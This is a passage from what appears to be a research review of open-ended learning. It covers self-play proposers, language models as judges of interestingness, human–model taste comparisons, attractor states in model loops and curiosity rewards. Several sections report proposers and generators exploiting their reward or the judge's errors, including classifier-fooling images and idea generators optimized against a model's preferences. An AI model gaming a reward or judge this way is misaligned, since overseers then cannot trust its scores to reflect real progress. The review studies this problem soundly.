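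CompassPlay therefore shows that self-play can work without a language model as judge. Self-play still needs a standard of what is worth learning, which CompassPlay takes from the reference problems. The 32 mathematics problems serve the same purpose as the Guide's idea of relevance, and someone had to select them. The team also had to add a fix for copying, much like those in the Guide's rubric, after seeing what the proposer did without it.

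### Short runs without a judge

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) prepare the model Qwen3-8B for one difficult programming problem at a time. For 50 steps, a proposer writes easier problems related to the target and a solver practises on them. The proposer's reward depends only on the solve rate and is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The method uses neither a judge nor a set of solved reference problems.

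In one case, the target problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest divisor it could share with a group of a given size, $K$, drawn from the list. The proposer's first practice problem was to find the largest whole number that divides at least $K$ numbers in the list. The second was to count how many numbers in the list each divisor divides, and the third combined the first two for each number in turn. These are sensible steps towards the target, though no judge had scored them for relevance.

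However, the proposer's prompt included an instruction to make problems relevant, by working out which skills the target requires and proposing a problem that practises them. Each problem came with a program that solved it, and the system rewrote the problem statement to match what the program did. A filter rejected programs that crashed, took too long or always gave the same output, and the proposer lost reward for them.

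The team tested the method on 28 programming problems that the model could solve only some of the time. With no way to check answers to the target problems, self-play raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first ten steps. The model improved very little on the nine hardest problems, which it had originally solved at most 10% of the time.

Self-play can work without a separate judge over a short run with a clear target, but it is unknown whether that would last. The proposer writes at most 800 problems in 50 steps, while in Self-Guided Self-Play the lack of a Guide began to show only after the proposer had written roughly 100,000. Yoshiyama and colleagues found that the practice programs became more varied during training, which is a good sign, but that the wording of the problems grew less similar to the target after an early peak.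 That could mean the proposer had moved on to component skills, or that it was starting to drift away from the target. They warn that a proposer can drift towards problems that exploit its reward, and they recommend monitoring for this.

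## Do models and people find the same things interesting?

OMNI, SENSEI and related systems rely on the assumption that a foundation model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting. Their experiments test this only indirectly, because an agent can benefit from a judge that merely removes duplicates, and it can fail even when the judge recognizes what is interesting if another part of the system is weak. A more direct test is to show people and models the same problems, games, pictures or theorems and compare their judgments.

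### Solving problems and choosing them

AI's recent successes in mathematics provide little evidence about whether models can pick out problems worth solving. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own. But as Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, this work pursued fixed goals that people had already stated. Mathematicians had decided long before that these problems were worth the effort.

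Solving problems overlaps with choosing them. A long proof requires many decisions about which intermediate results to try, and a model that makes those decisions well has some sense of what is worth proving. But that sense is tied to a goal, as is the relevance score in Self-Guided Self-Play. An open-ended system also has to choose problems when it has no goal.

### Average ratings

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Most of the study's 18 problems came from American school competitions or were variants the team wrote by hand, for example with larger numbers or an extra step. The team asked 12 language models the same questions, 20 times each.

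The researchers compared people's average rating of each problem with each model's using $R^2$, the squared correlation. It is 1 if the two sets of averages lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, $R^2$ between the groups was 0.72, so the best models predicted people's averages about as well as other people did.

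That supports the premise, but the test was fairly easy. The team included 28 + 13 among the 18 problems as a deliberately dull control, and ranking it last takes little judgment. With so few problems, one or two extreme cases can raise a correlation considerably. The 0.72 figure probably understates how well a perfect judge could do, because the half-groups were smaller than the full group and therefore noisier.

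### What an average hides

A model can match people's averages and still miss how much they disagree. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 four times. The averages are the same, but the model's answers show none of the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of $n$ ratings, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

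$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert x_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \rvert$$

where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest ratings in each set. In the example, the differences are 30, 10, 10 and 30, so the distance is 20.

Two random halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on average. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and nine of the other eleven models were between 18 and 22 points away. The distance also grows if a model rates everything higher than people do, so it does not measure spread alone.

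A survey of 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad supports the same conclusion, though. The team asked them how much each of 11 qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, generally matters in making a problem interesting. For every quality, the competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". When the team put the question to each model 50 times, most models used only one or two points on the scale for each quality.

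Combining several models' answers brought them closer to the human ratings. A pool of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 came within 9.1 points, about as close as people were to each other. The result was similar when the team chose the pool using some problems and tested it on others.

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both rely on one model to judge whether each task is interesting. If a third of people would find a task fascinating and the rest would find it dull, the model may label it boring every time. OMNI's agent almost never practises tasks with that label, so tasks that appeal only to a minority could disappear from the curriculum.

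### Interest or difficulty?

Mishra and colleagues also compared each rater's interest scores with the same rater's difficulty scores. The $R^2$ between the two averaged 0.47 for people. It was around 0.9 for models that reason at length before answering and above 0.8 for most other models. Averaging may explain part of this gap. The models' figures seem to come from averages over many answers, whereas each person rated a problem only once, and noise in single ratings weakens a correlation.

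If the gap is real, it is a problem for the repair. The agent's success rates already measure how hard a task is, so a judge that mostly equates interesting with difficult adds little information.

Models may also give novelty too little weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviewers do.

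### Games that nobody has played

People have discussed competition problems online for years, so a model may have read their opinions. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by using 121 board games, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. The games are variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, a player needs seven pieces in a row on a 10-by-10 board to win, and in another, whoever makes three in a row loses. More than 450 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated how a game would turn out or how much fun it would be. About 20 people answered each question for each game.

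Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings of fun poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people's ratings than simpler ones. For some games, people split into a group that expected fun and a group that did not, and most models missed the split. In the written reasoning examined from six of the models, nearly all responses mentioned how challenging and strategically rich the game was, but only 48% to 74% mentioned novelty, depending on the model.

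For 78 of the games, the team could estimate the outcome under perfect play. GPT-5 predicted these outcomes better than people or any other language model in the study. But o3, an earlier and less accurate model, made predictions that were closer to people's. A model that analyses a game better may therefore be a worse guide to how people see it, although fun has no correct answer to test this against. In the mathematics study too, the small Mistral 7B came closest to the spread of human ratings, while o3 was the furthest away.

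### One picture or two

SENSEI trains its reward on GPT-4's choices between pairs of pictures. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tested how closely GPT-4o's choices match people's, using 1,000 everyday photographs from Flickr. They first showed people and GPT-4o one picture at a time and asked whether it was interesting. Both said yes to nearly every picture, so their agreement of above 90% is almost no evidence that they tell interesting pictures from dull ones in the same way. Any system that asks a model to judge one item at a time may also get a yes to nearly everything. This may be why OMNI-EPIC's second check let through all but one of the tasks in the main run.

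The researchers then formed 2,500 random pairs and asked five people which picture in each was more interesting. At least four of the five agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was strongly biased toward the second picture. In 36% of the pairs, it chose whichever picture came second, even after the researchers swapped the order. They discarded those pairs, and on the rest GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time, or 73.8% where at least four people had agreed. Always choosing the second picture should match the majority about half the time, so including the discarded pairs would lower the 66.2% to about 60%.

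GPT-4o still did better than the earlier methods in the comparison, which included a model of beauty and a count of Flickr comments. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because what interests people is hard to predict. A small model trained on people's own choices predicted the clear human preferences only 77.5% of the time, and one trained on GPT-4o's choices predicted them 73.4% of the time.

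The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o judge as different people would by telling it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and younger or older. It made the same choices under all eight combinations on 116 pairs for which the order of the pictures did not matter. This fits the finding from the mathematics ratings that a single model tends to express one taste.

### Research ideas

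A person can find a photograph interesting without doing anything about it, but an open-ended learner has to spend time on whatever it finds interesting. Research ideas are a closer comparison, because they also take time to pursue. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, had GPT-4 write research proposals for 110 group leaders of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. Each proposal drew on the leader's recent papers and those of a possible collaborator. The leaders rated 4,451 of these proposals from 1 to 5 for interest. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

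The researchers then had GPT-4o predict the ratings by repeatedly choosing the more interesting of two ideas. The resulting ranking put an idea rated 4 or 5 above one with a lower rating 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 60%. A small neural network trained on some of the leaders' ratings scored 63% using only statistics about the concepts each idea combined, such as how often earlier papers had mentioned them. Only one person rated each idea, so the study cannot show how well another scientist would have predicted the ratings.

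In a later addition to the study, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for six of the leaders. Their ideas averaged a rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for the newer GPT-5.2's. These differences are well within the margin of error. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the comparison doesn't measure people's best work.

Even an expert's interest in an idea can be a poor guide to its value. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea about language models, 19 of them written by experts and 24 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which expert reviewers rated without knowing where the idea came from. Other reviewers had rated the ideas before anyone carried them out. The table gives the average ratings on a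 scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before anyone had carried them out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although these differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Careless work does not seem to explain the larger drop, since reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea.

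For the AI ideas, the excitement ratings before and after were negatively correlated. A model that perfectly predicted experts' first impressions would therefore have chosen badly among these ideas. The AI Scientist relies on the same kind of judgment when it rates its own ideas before running any experiments.

### What mathematicians single out

People may answer a survey differently from how they choose in their own work, so Gangloff studied which theorems mathematicians have singled out in practice. The main source was Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, which contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Contributors list 3,205 of these as the main results of their files. Another 414 appear on curated lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems and one of topics in an undergraduate curriculum. The documentation refers to 1,684 theorems by name, such as Fermat's little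 theorem.

Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. The first uses 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved a theorem. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. The probability that mathematicians single out a theorem $x$ is then

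$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k \varphi_k(x))}}$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's percentile on feature $k$ within its subfield. The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to the mathematicians' choices. The second method asks a language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-32B, how significant mathematicians would consider the theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a landmark. The theorem's name is hidden from the model.

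The table shows how often each method gave a higher rank to a theorem that mathematicians had singled out than to another theorem from the same subfield. Ranking at random would do this 50% of the time.

| | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model, statement only | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

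The features had two advantages over the language model in this comparison. They used information about the proof, and their weights were fitted to the mathematicians' choices. When Gangloff also showed the model the proofs, for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, the model roughly matched the features on main results and named results and did better on the curated lists. A general-purpose model can therefore predict mathematicians' choices about as well as a formula fitted to them. Combining the model and the features still improved the predictions, so each used information that the other lacked.

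Simple recall of famous statements does not explain the model's lead on the curated lists. The lead was about as large for the undergraduate curriculum as for the lists of landmark theorems, and the model trailed the features on named results, which should be the easiest to recognise. Gangloff concludes that the model has learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. This helps with classical theorems, but an exploring agent must judge new results that are not yet in the canon.

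One set of weights worked for all three kinds of choice, keeping between 91% and 99% of the above-chance predictive power of separately fitted weights. Separate weights for each subfield did not help. Individual authors had small but stable preferences of their own. File documentation, curated lists and names mostly record what a community settled on, which averages out much of the difference between individuals. These results are therefore compatible with the wide disagreement among the people who rated competition problems. The communities also share a mathematical education, so their agreement does not show that minds of another kind would agree with them.

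### Papers newer than the model

Outside formal libraries, the language model did better than the features. Gangloff collected about 20,000 mathematics papers from 2010 to 2018 and tested how well each method could identify the results that a paper's authors had chosen to state in the introduction. The model ranked such a result above another from the same paper 67% of the time. Ranking by features of the statement did so 53% of the time and by features of the proof 63%, partly because informal proofs leave many dependencies unstated.

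The model might have read these papers during training and remembered their main results. To test this, Gangloff repeated the comparison on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the model's release. Its score would have fallen if it had depended on memory, but it rose slightly, from 67% to 70%. The features' score also rose, which Gangloff attributes to the newer papers having more complete source files. Those files may have affected the model's score too. The test is still good evidence that the model recognises something about the results themselves.

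The model did much worse with definitions. It ranked Mathlib's main definitions above others only 55% of the time, while measures of their use in later work did so 68% of the time. For theorems, later use added nothing to the features. A definition seems to be valuable because of the theorems it makes possible, so its value is hard to see when someone first proposes it. Tasks that matter mainly as steps towards other tasks, like collecting the smaller piles of wood in Craftax, are hard to judge for a similar reason.

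### Real theorems and dull variants

Telling a central theorem from a minor lemma is easier than the job the repair was designed for, which is to reject tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. Gangloff's most relevant experiment therefore compared real theorems with dull variants of them. Take the theorem that for every number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$. The following invented variants match the four types in the experiment:

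- A specialization: there is a prime larger than 1,000.
- A weakening: for every $n$ there is a larger number that is either prime or divisible by ten.
- A generalization: for every $n$ and $k$ there are at least $k$ primes larger than $n$.
- A trivial variant: for every $n$ there is a prime larger than $n + 1$.

All four are true and follow easily from the original. They are the mathematical equivalent of collecting seven pieces of wood after six.

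Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B write such variants for theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and kept those that Lean accepted as well-formed and another model could prove. This produced 1,467 groups, each with one real theorem and its variants, typically six statements in all. The test was whether a method ranked the real theorem first.

| | All variants | Without trivial variants |
|---|---|---|
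| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Computed features, with weights from main results | 28% | 37% |
| Language model | 34% | 45% |
| Features with new weights, including the preceding text | 55% | 62% |

The language model did better than chance, but even without the trivial variants it ranked the real theorem first in fewer than half of the groups. The features in the last row appear to do much better, but most of their success came from measuring how predictable a statement was from the text before it in the file. That text was written to lead up to the real theorem, so it helps reveal which statement is real. An agent exploring new mathematics would have no such text.

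Without this clue, the features identified the real theorem in only 33% of all groups, about as often as the language model. Even that result came partly from learning how the variants were made. Gangloff refitted the weights with one type of variant left out, removed features that directly revealed how a variant had been built, and tested the new weights on that type. The remaining features ranked the real theorem above a weakening or a generalization only slightly more than half the time, and above a specialization 16% of the time.

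Some of the variants may not have been dull. No mathematician checked them, and a generalization can be worth more than the original theorem. Which of two close versions appears in Mathlib may also reflect convention or convenience. The model that judged the variants had also written them, so it may be biased towards its own phrasing. It is also a 2024 model, and a current one might do considerably better.

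The test was also harder than OMNI's because the model rated each statement without seeing the others. OMNI's model is told what the agent can already do, and a model given the theorem about primes should easily recognize that a prime larger than 1,000 adds nothing. The poor result therefore matters most for SENSEI and Self-Guided Self-Play, whose judges have no such record. But even OMNI's judge needs its own sense of what is interesting when it has to choose which of several new, similar versions of a task the agent should learn first.

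## What happens when the judge is optimized against or left to run?

Training is a harsher test of a judge than comparisons with people, which use problems, pictures and theorems that nobody designed to get a high rating from it. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to OMNI as well, because any model of interestingness will show pathologies once a program optimizes against it. Their example is a task generator that learns to produce whatever the model rates as interesting, until a high rating no longer indicates that a task is interesting. A judge might also fail without this pressure, because if a system keeps feeding a model its own output, the results may settle into patterns that the model favours.

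### A filter and a target

The harm from a judge's errors depends on how hard a program searches for high scores. For example, a judge might score a million possible tasks out of 10, correctly giving 100,000 interesting ones between 5 and 8, mistakenly giving 100 dull ones a 9, and giving the rest less than 5. A filter that admits every task scoring at least 5 would let through 100,100 tasks, of which only about 0.1% are dull. A program that searches for the highest score would end up with only dull ones. The judge would still look almost perfect in a test on randomly chosen tasks, because it is wrong about only 1 in 10,000.

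OMNI uses its language model only to filter tasks, so its agent gains nothing by finding a task that the model overrates. This protection weakens if the task generator also learns from the model's decisions, because the generator can then learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Pictures evolved for a classifier

A well-known example is *Innovation Engines* (2015), by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, which proposes pairing an evolutionary algorithm that produces candidates with a neural network that recognises which are interesting. For pictures, the network was an image classifier, which estimates how likely an image is to belong to each of a fixed set of categories. A picture counted as a discovery if the classifier placed it in some category with more confidence than any earlier picture.

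The three researchers used the same kind of search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. It picks one of these at random and changes it slightly, and the classifier scores the result. If the new image beats the current best in a category, it replaces that image. In one version, each image comes from a small network that starts simple and grows more complex, which favours regular patterns.

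The search found images that people could not recognise but that the classifier labelled with near certainty. The examples that Nautilus describes scored at least 99.6%, and Clune told the magazine that he didn't think anyone had "a very good handle on why this is happening". Some of the images also succeeded as abstract art, although the judges of an art contest made that assessment, not the classifier. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the contest accepted images of this kind and had an acceptance rate of 35.5%.

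On the website Picbreeder, people had used the same image encoding to breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed these pictures to a classifier, its first guess was often related to the name the breeder had given the picture. The encoding was therefore not the reason that labels could become meaningless when pictures were selected by the classifier's own score.

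Zhang and colleagues, who include Clune, cite *Innovation Engines* among earlier attempts to measure novelty or diversity, and they say optimization in this line of work often led to pathological results. The comparison with a foundation model is imperfect because an image classifier has to choose among its categories, while a vision-language model can label a picture as showing nothing in particular. This makes the simplest kind of fooling image easier to reject, but a program could still search for pictures that the newer model scores too highly.

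### Feedback from people

Zhang and colleagues propose open-endedness with human feedback as a remedy. Designers start with a foundation model that already has some sense of what interests people, fine-tune it on people's evaluations of its judgments, and repeat the evaluation and fine-tuning as often as necessary. The method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences because the quality they want is easy to recognise but hard to define. Repetition matters because the generator may produce its most misleading tasks only after it has learned to satisfy the judge, so people can't correct the judge's response to those tasks in advance.

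Nobody appears to have built this whole loop for an open-ended learner. The closest work, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), used citations as feedback from the scientific community. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, it formed 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

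The table shows the results for their largest Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| What the judge predicted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
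| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version of the judge trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so it had learned something more general than which topics were popular in one field. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, which suggests that a strong general-purpose model already captures much of what training on citations would add.

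Tong and colleagues then took the step that Zhang and colleagues had warned about. They used a smaller version of the judge to train a generator of research ideas. Given a recent paper, the generator writes a group of $G$ follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea earns its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{G-1}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of other ideas in the group that idea $i$ beats. Because every comparison has one winner, these rewards always average one half, whether the ideas are improving or the generator is exploiting a weakness in the judge. But the training rule penalizes the generator for moving too far from the original model, which limits how far it can go to find such weaknesses.

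After training, the larger of two generators beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons, according to a majority vote of three other language models. But a generator trained with the judge as it was before learning from citations won 73.0%. Most of the advantage over an even split therefore came from optimizing against a language model's existing preferences. The ideas may have improved, or the generator may have learned a style that language models generally favour. The evaluation relied mainly on language models, and nobody carried out the ideas.

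This method also lacks the most important part of the proposed remedy, because the judge received no human verdicts on the generator's own ideas. The citations it uses are for papers that people wrote, and the judge stayed fixed while the generator trained. Other projects use other kinds of feedback. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses evidence of institutions' judgments, and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) aims to capture the taste of individual researchers.

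### Feeding a model its own output

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a process tends to settle into. To see whether language models have them, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took the first sentence of each of 450 documents and had models rephrase it 50 times in a row. Each time, the model received only an instruction and the latest version, so the next sentence depended on nothing earlier:

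$$s^{(t+1)} \sim T(\cdot \mid s^{(t)})$$

Here $s^{(t)}$ is the sentence after $t$ rounds, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible rephrasing. If the model always chooses the most probable next word, the same input should give the same output, so the first repeated sentence starts an endless cycle. One model began alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" after a single step.

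Repetition took longer to appear when the model chose its words with some randomness. Alternating between two prompts, or between two different models, also increased the number of distinct sentences, but some still repeated. The repetition is partly due to the task, because there are only so many ways to rephrase a short sentence without changing its meaning. Longer sentences generally led to more variants.

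Loops that alternate between pictures and descriptions behave similarly. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), such loops went through between 1.6 and 2.0 cycles on average, depending on what the first picture showed. From the tenth round on, fewer than 40% of the loops that began with a toilet or a fire hydrant still showed that object, but this didn't happen with people, elephants, trains or apples. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that successive pictures generally had a similarity above 0.75 (the maximum is 1) from the second round on.

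### Models in conversation

A conversation has two participants who can see earlier turns, so it could wander further. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or a different model. They embedded each response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mainly differences in style and approach.

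When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began in a shared region and moved towards regions characteristic of each model. The pattern persisted when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

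One of their measures is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model $A$, they divide the average squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of $A$'s own responses:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

They take a value above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model exceeded it. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres:

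$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

The score is therefore at least 1 for any data, and two identical groups would score 2. The reported values run from 1.5 to 4.1, and half of them are below 2. The plots, the repeated debates and the mixed pairs are better evidence of distinct regions, though the regions probably overlap more than the score suggests.

Ko and Geiping also recount a more extreme case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a very small vocabulary. This "spiritual bliss" state is narrow and recurs reliably, like a degenerate attractor. But no measure of novelty or interest rewarded it, so it shows what a model drifts towards without showing which tasks the model would choose.

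### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models favour much the same patterns, which would make combining models less likely to avoid those patterns. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and measured the similarity between answers using embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

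Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded that level, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the baseline, a substantial effect but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

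Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than models. In the critics' sample, 80.5% of metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have used that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most had come from language models. They did show that the prompt affects variety. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, for example, made the embeddings more varied and reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

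The *Artificial Hivemind* study also tested models as judges, which is closer to their role in OMNI. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer or pair of answers, 31,250 in all. Models' ratings matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed and when the answers were similar in quality. An open-ended learner faces this kind of choice once a filter has removed the obviously poor tasks.

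### What an archive and an environment change

Most of these experiments lack two things that systems such as OMNI-EPIC have. The table compares what influences the next step in each.

| Process | What the next step receives | Archive of past results | Feedback from an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rephrasing | The latest sentence | No | No |
| Picture and description loop | The latest picture or description | No | No |
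| Debate between models | The conversation so far | No | No |
| OMNI-EPIC | Selected earlier tasks and whether the robot learned them | Yes | Yes |

An archive makes exact repetition easy to detect and can slow a drift towards one theme. Suppose each new task copies the theme of an earlier task 90% of the time and otherwise uses the model's favourite theme. If the earlier task is always the latest one, the chance that the next task has some other theme halves about every seven steps. If the system instead picks the earlier task at random from a growing archive of $N$ tasks, the other themes' share of the archive shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, so it halves only when the archive has grown about a thousandfold. This calculation ignores everything else that affects a proposal, but it shows why a quick collapse in a rephrasing loop does not imply one in task selection.

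The calculation also shows that an archive alone does not necessarily stop the drift. When a model writes the archived tasks, it receives its own output as examples, and the themes it produces most often gradually fill the archive. OMNI-EPIC's longest runs had 200 iterations, too few to show a drift this slow.

An environment supplies information that the model did not write. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, the robot's failures changed what the system proposed next. A rephrasing loop gets no such information. However, OMNI-EPIC's feedback is only partly independent, because a language model also wrote the success detectors. The feedback also cannot show that a task is dull.

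### Which design choices should delay failure?

Outside verification has some of the best support. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained language models on their own output for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that a separate, larger model rated highest. The larger model checked whether a passage contained recoverable information, was consistent and kept its meaning in a summary.

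Guo and colleagues measured how systematically similar sentence structures expressed similar meanings. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Checking the passages kept the score from falling this way, but discarding text at random did not. The checker was itself a language model, and training on the best 70% puts much less pressure on it than using its judgments as a reward would. The results therefore support independent checking, but they do not show that a checker can withstand a determined search for its errors.

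It is harder to get an incorrect answer past a formal checker than past a language model judge. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the frozen Guide stayed useful through a long run, but its score counted only if the solver could prove the problem in Lean, so the proposer could not earn reward from a high Guide score alone.

Using the judge as a filter instead of a reward should also help, for the reason illustrated by the example of a million tasks. OMNI's filter improved learning, while optimizing against a classifier produced meaningless pictures and a fixed interest reward left SENSEI's agents waiting beside a chest. This evidence is indirect, because the systems differ in many other ways and none of the experiments used the same judge as both filter and reward.

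Memory affects whether new information has a lasting effect. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted new text partway through. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens (about 300 words) moved it out of its original pattern and kept it out in about 36% of runs. This rose to about 50% when the loop kept its full history, and to between 75% and 80% with longer insertions as well. The short memory often lost the inserted text before the end. By the same reasoning, a surprising result in an archive can only redirect a task generator if the system keeps showing it to the model. However, a long memory preserves misleading text as well as useful results.

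Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each mislabel 10% of tasks, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when they all mislabel the same tasks. The similarity between models suggests that the real figure would be in between. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which replaces Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, gives the models contrasting traits, such as preferring swirling whirlpools or acting like a plumber looking for leaks. Such specific instructions may vary a model's choices more than telling it a person's age or sex, which had no effect on the pictures GPT-4o preferred.

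There is a strong argument for updating the judge but little direct evidence. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024 did just as well on papers from 2025, so a year's change in scientific fashion did not make it obsolete. A generator that searches for the judge's errors could make it unreliable much sooner. Citations would arrive too slowly to correct the judge, since people would have to turn the generator's ideas into papers and wait for others to cite them. People could rate the ideas directly, but Si and colleagues' experiment shows that even experts' first impressions can be misleading.

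## Can curiosity be repaired without human judgments?

Some researchers instead compute interest from the learner's own state, such as its errors, uncertainty or recent progress. These measures need no foundation model, so they do not inherit that model's preferences or blind spots. The learner must still lose interest in both noise and trivial variation, and researchers have made far more progress on noise.

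### Getting past the television

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to learning progress and make it cheap enough to compute at every step. A predictor guesses the next observation, and a second network estimates how large an error the predictor's previous version would typically have made in the same situation. The reward is the difference:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

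Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current predictor's mean squared error, and $g$ is the second network's estimate of the same quantity before the last round of training. If training has halved the error in a corridor, the reward there is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In front of a screen of static, the error varies from frame to frame but its average stays the same, so the reward averages zero.

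Using an estimate of the typical error, rather than single samples, is important. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that Schmidhuber's 1991 method, which compares single samples, still rewards noise and can make an agent do worse than random wandering. Schmidhuber had expected the fluctuations from noise to cancel out over time.

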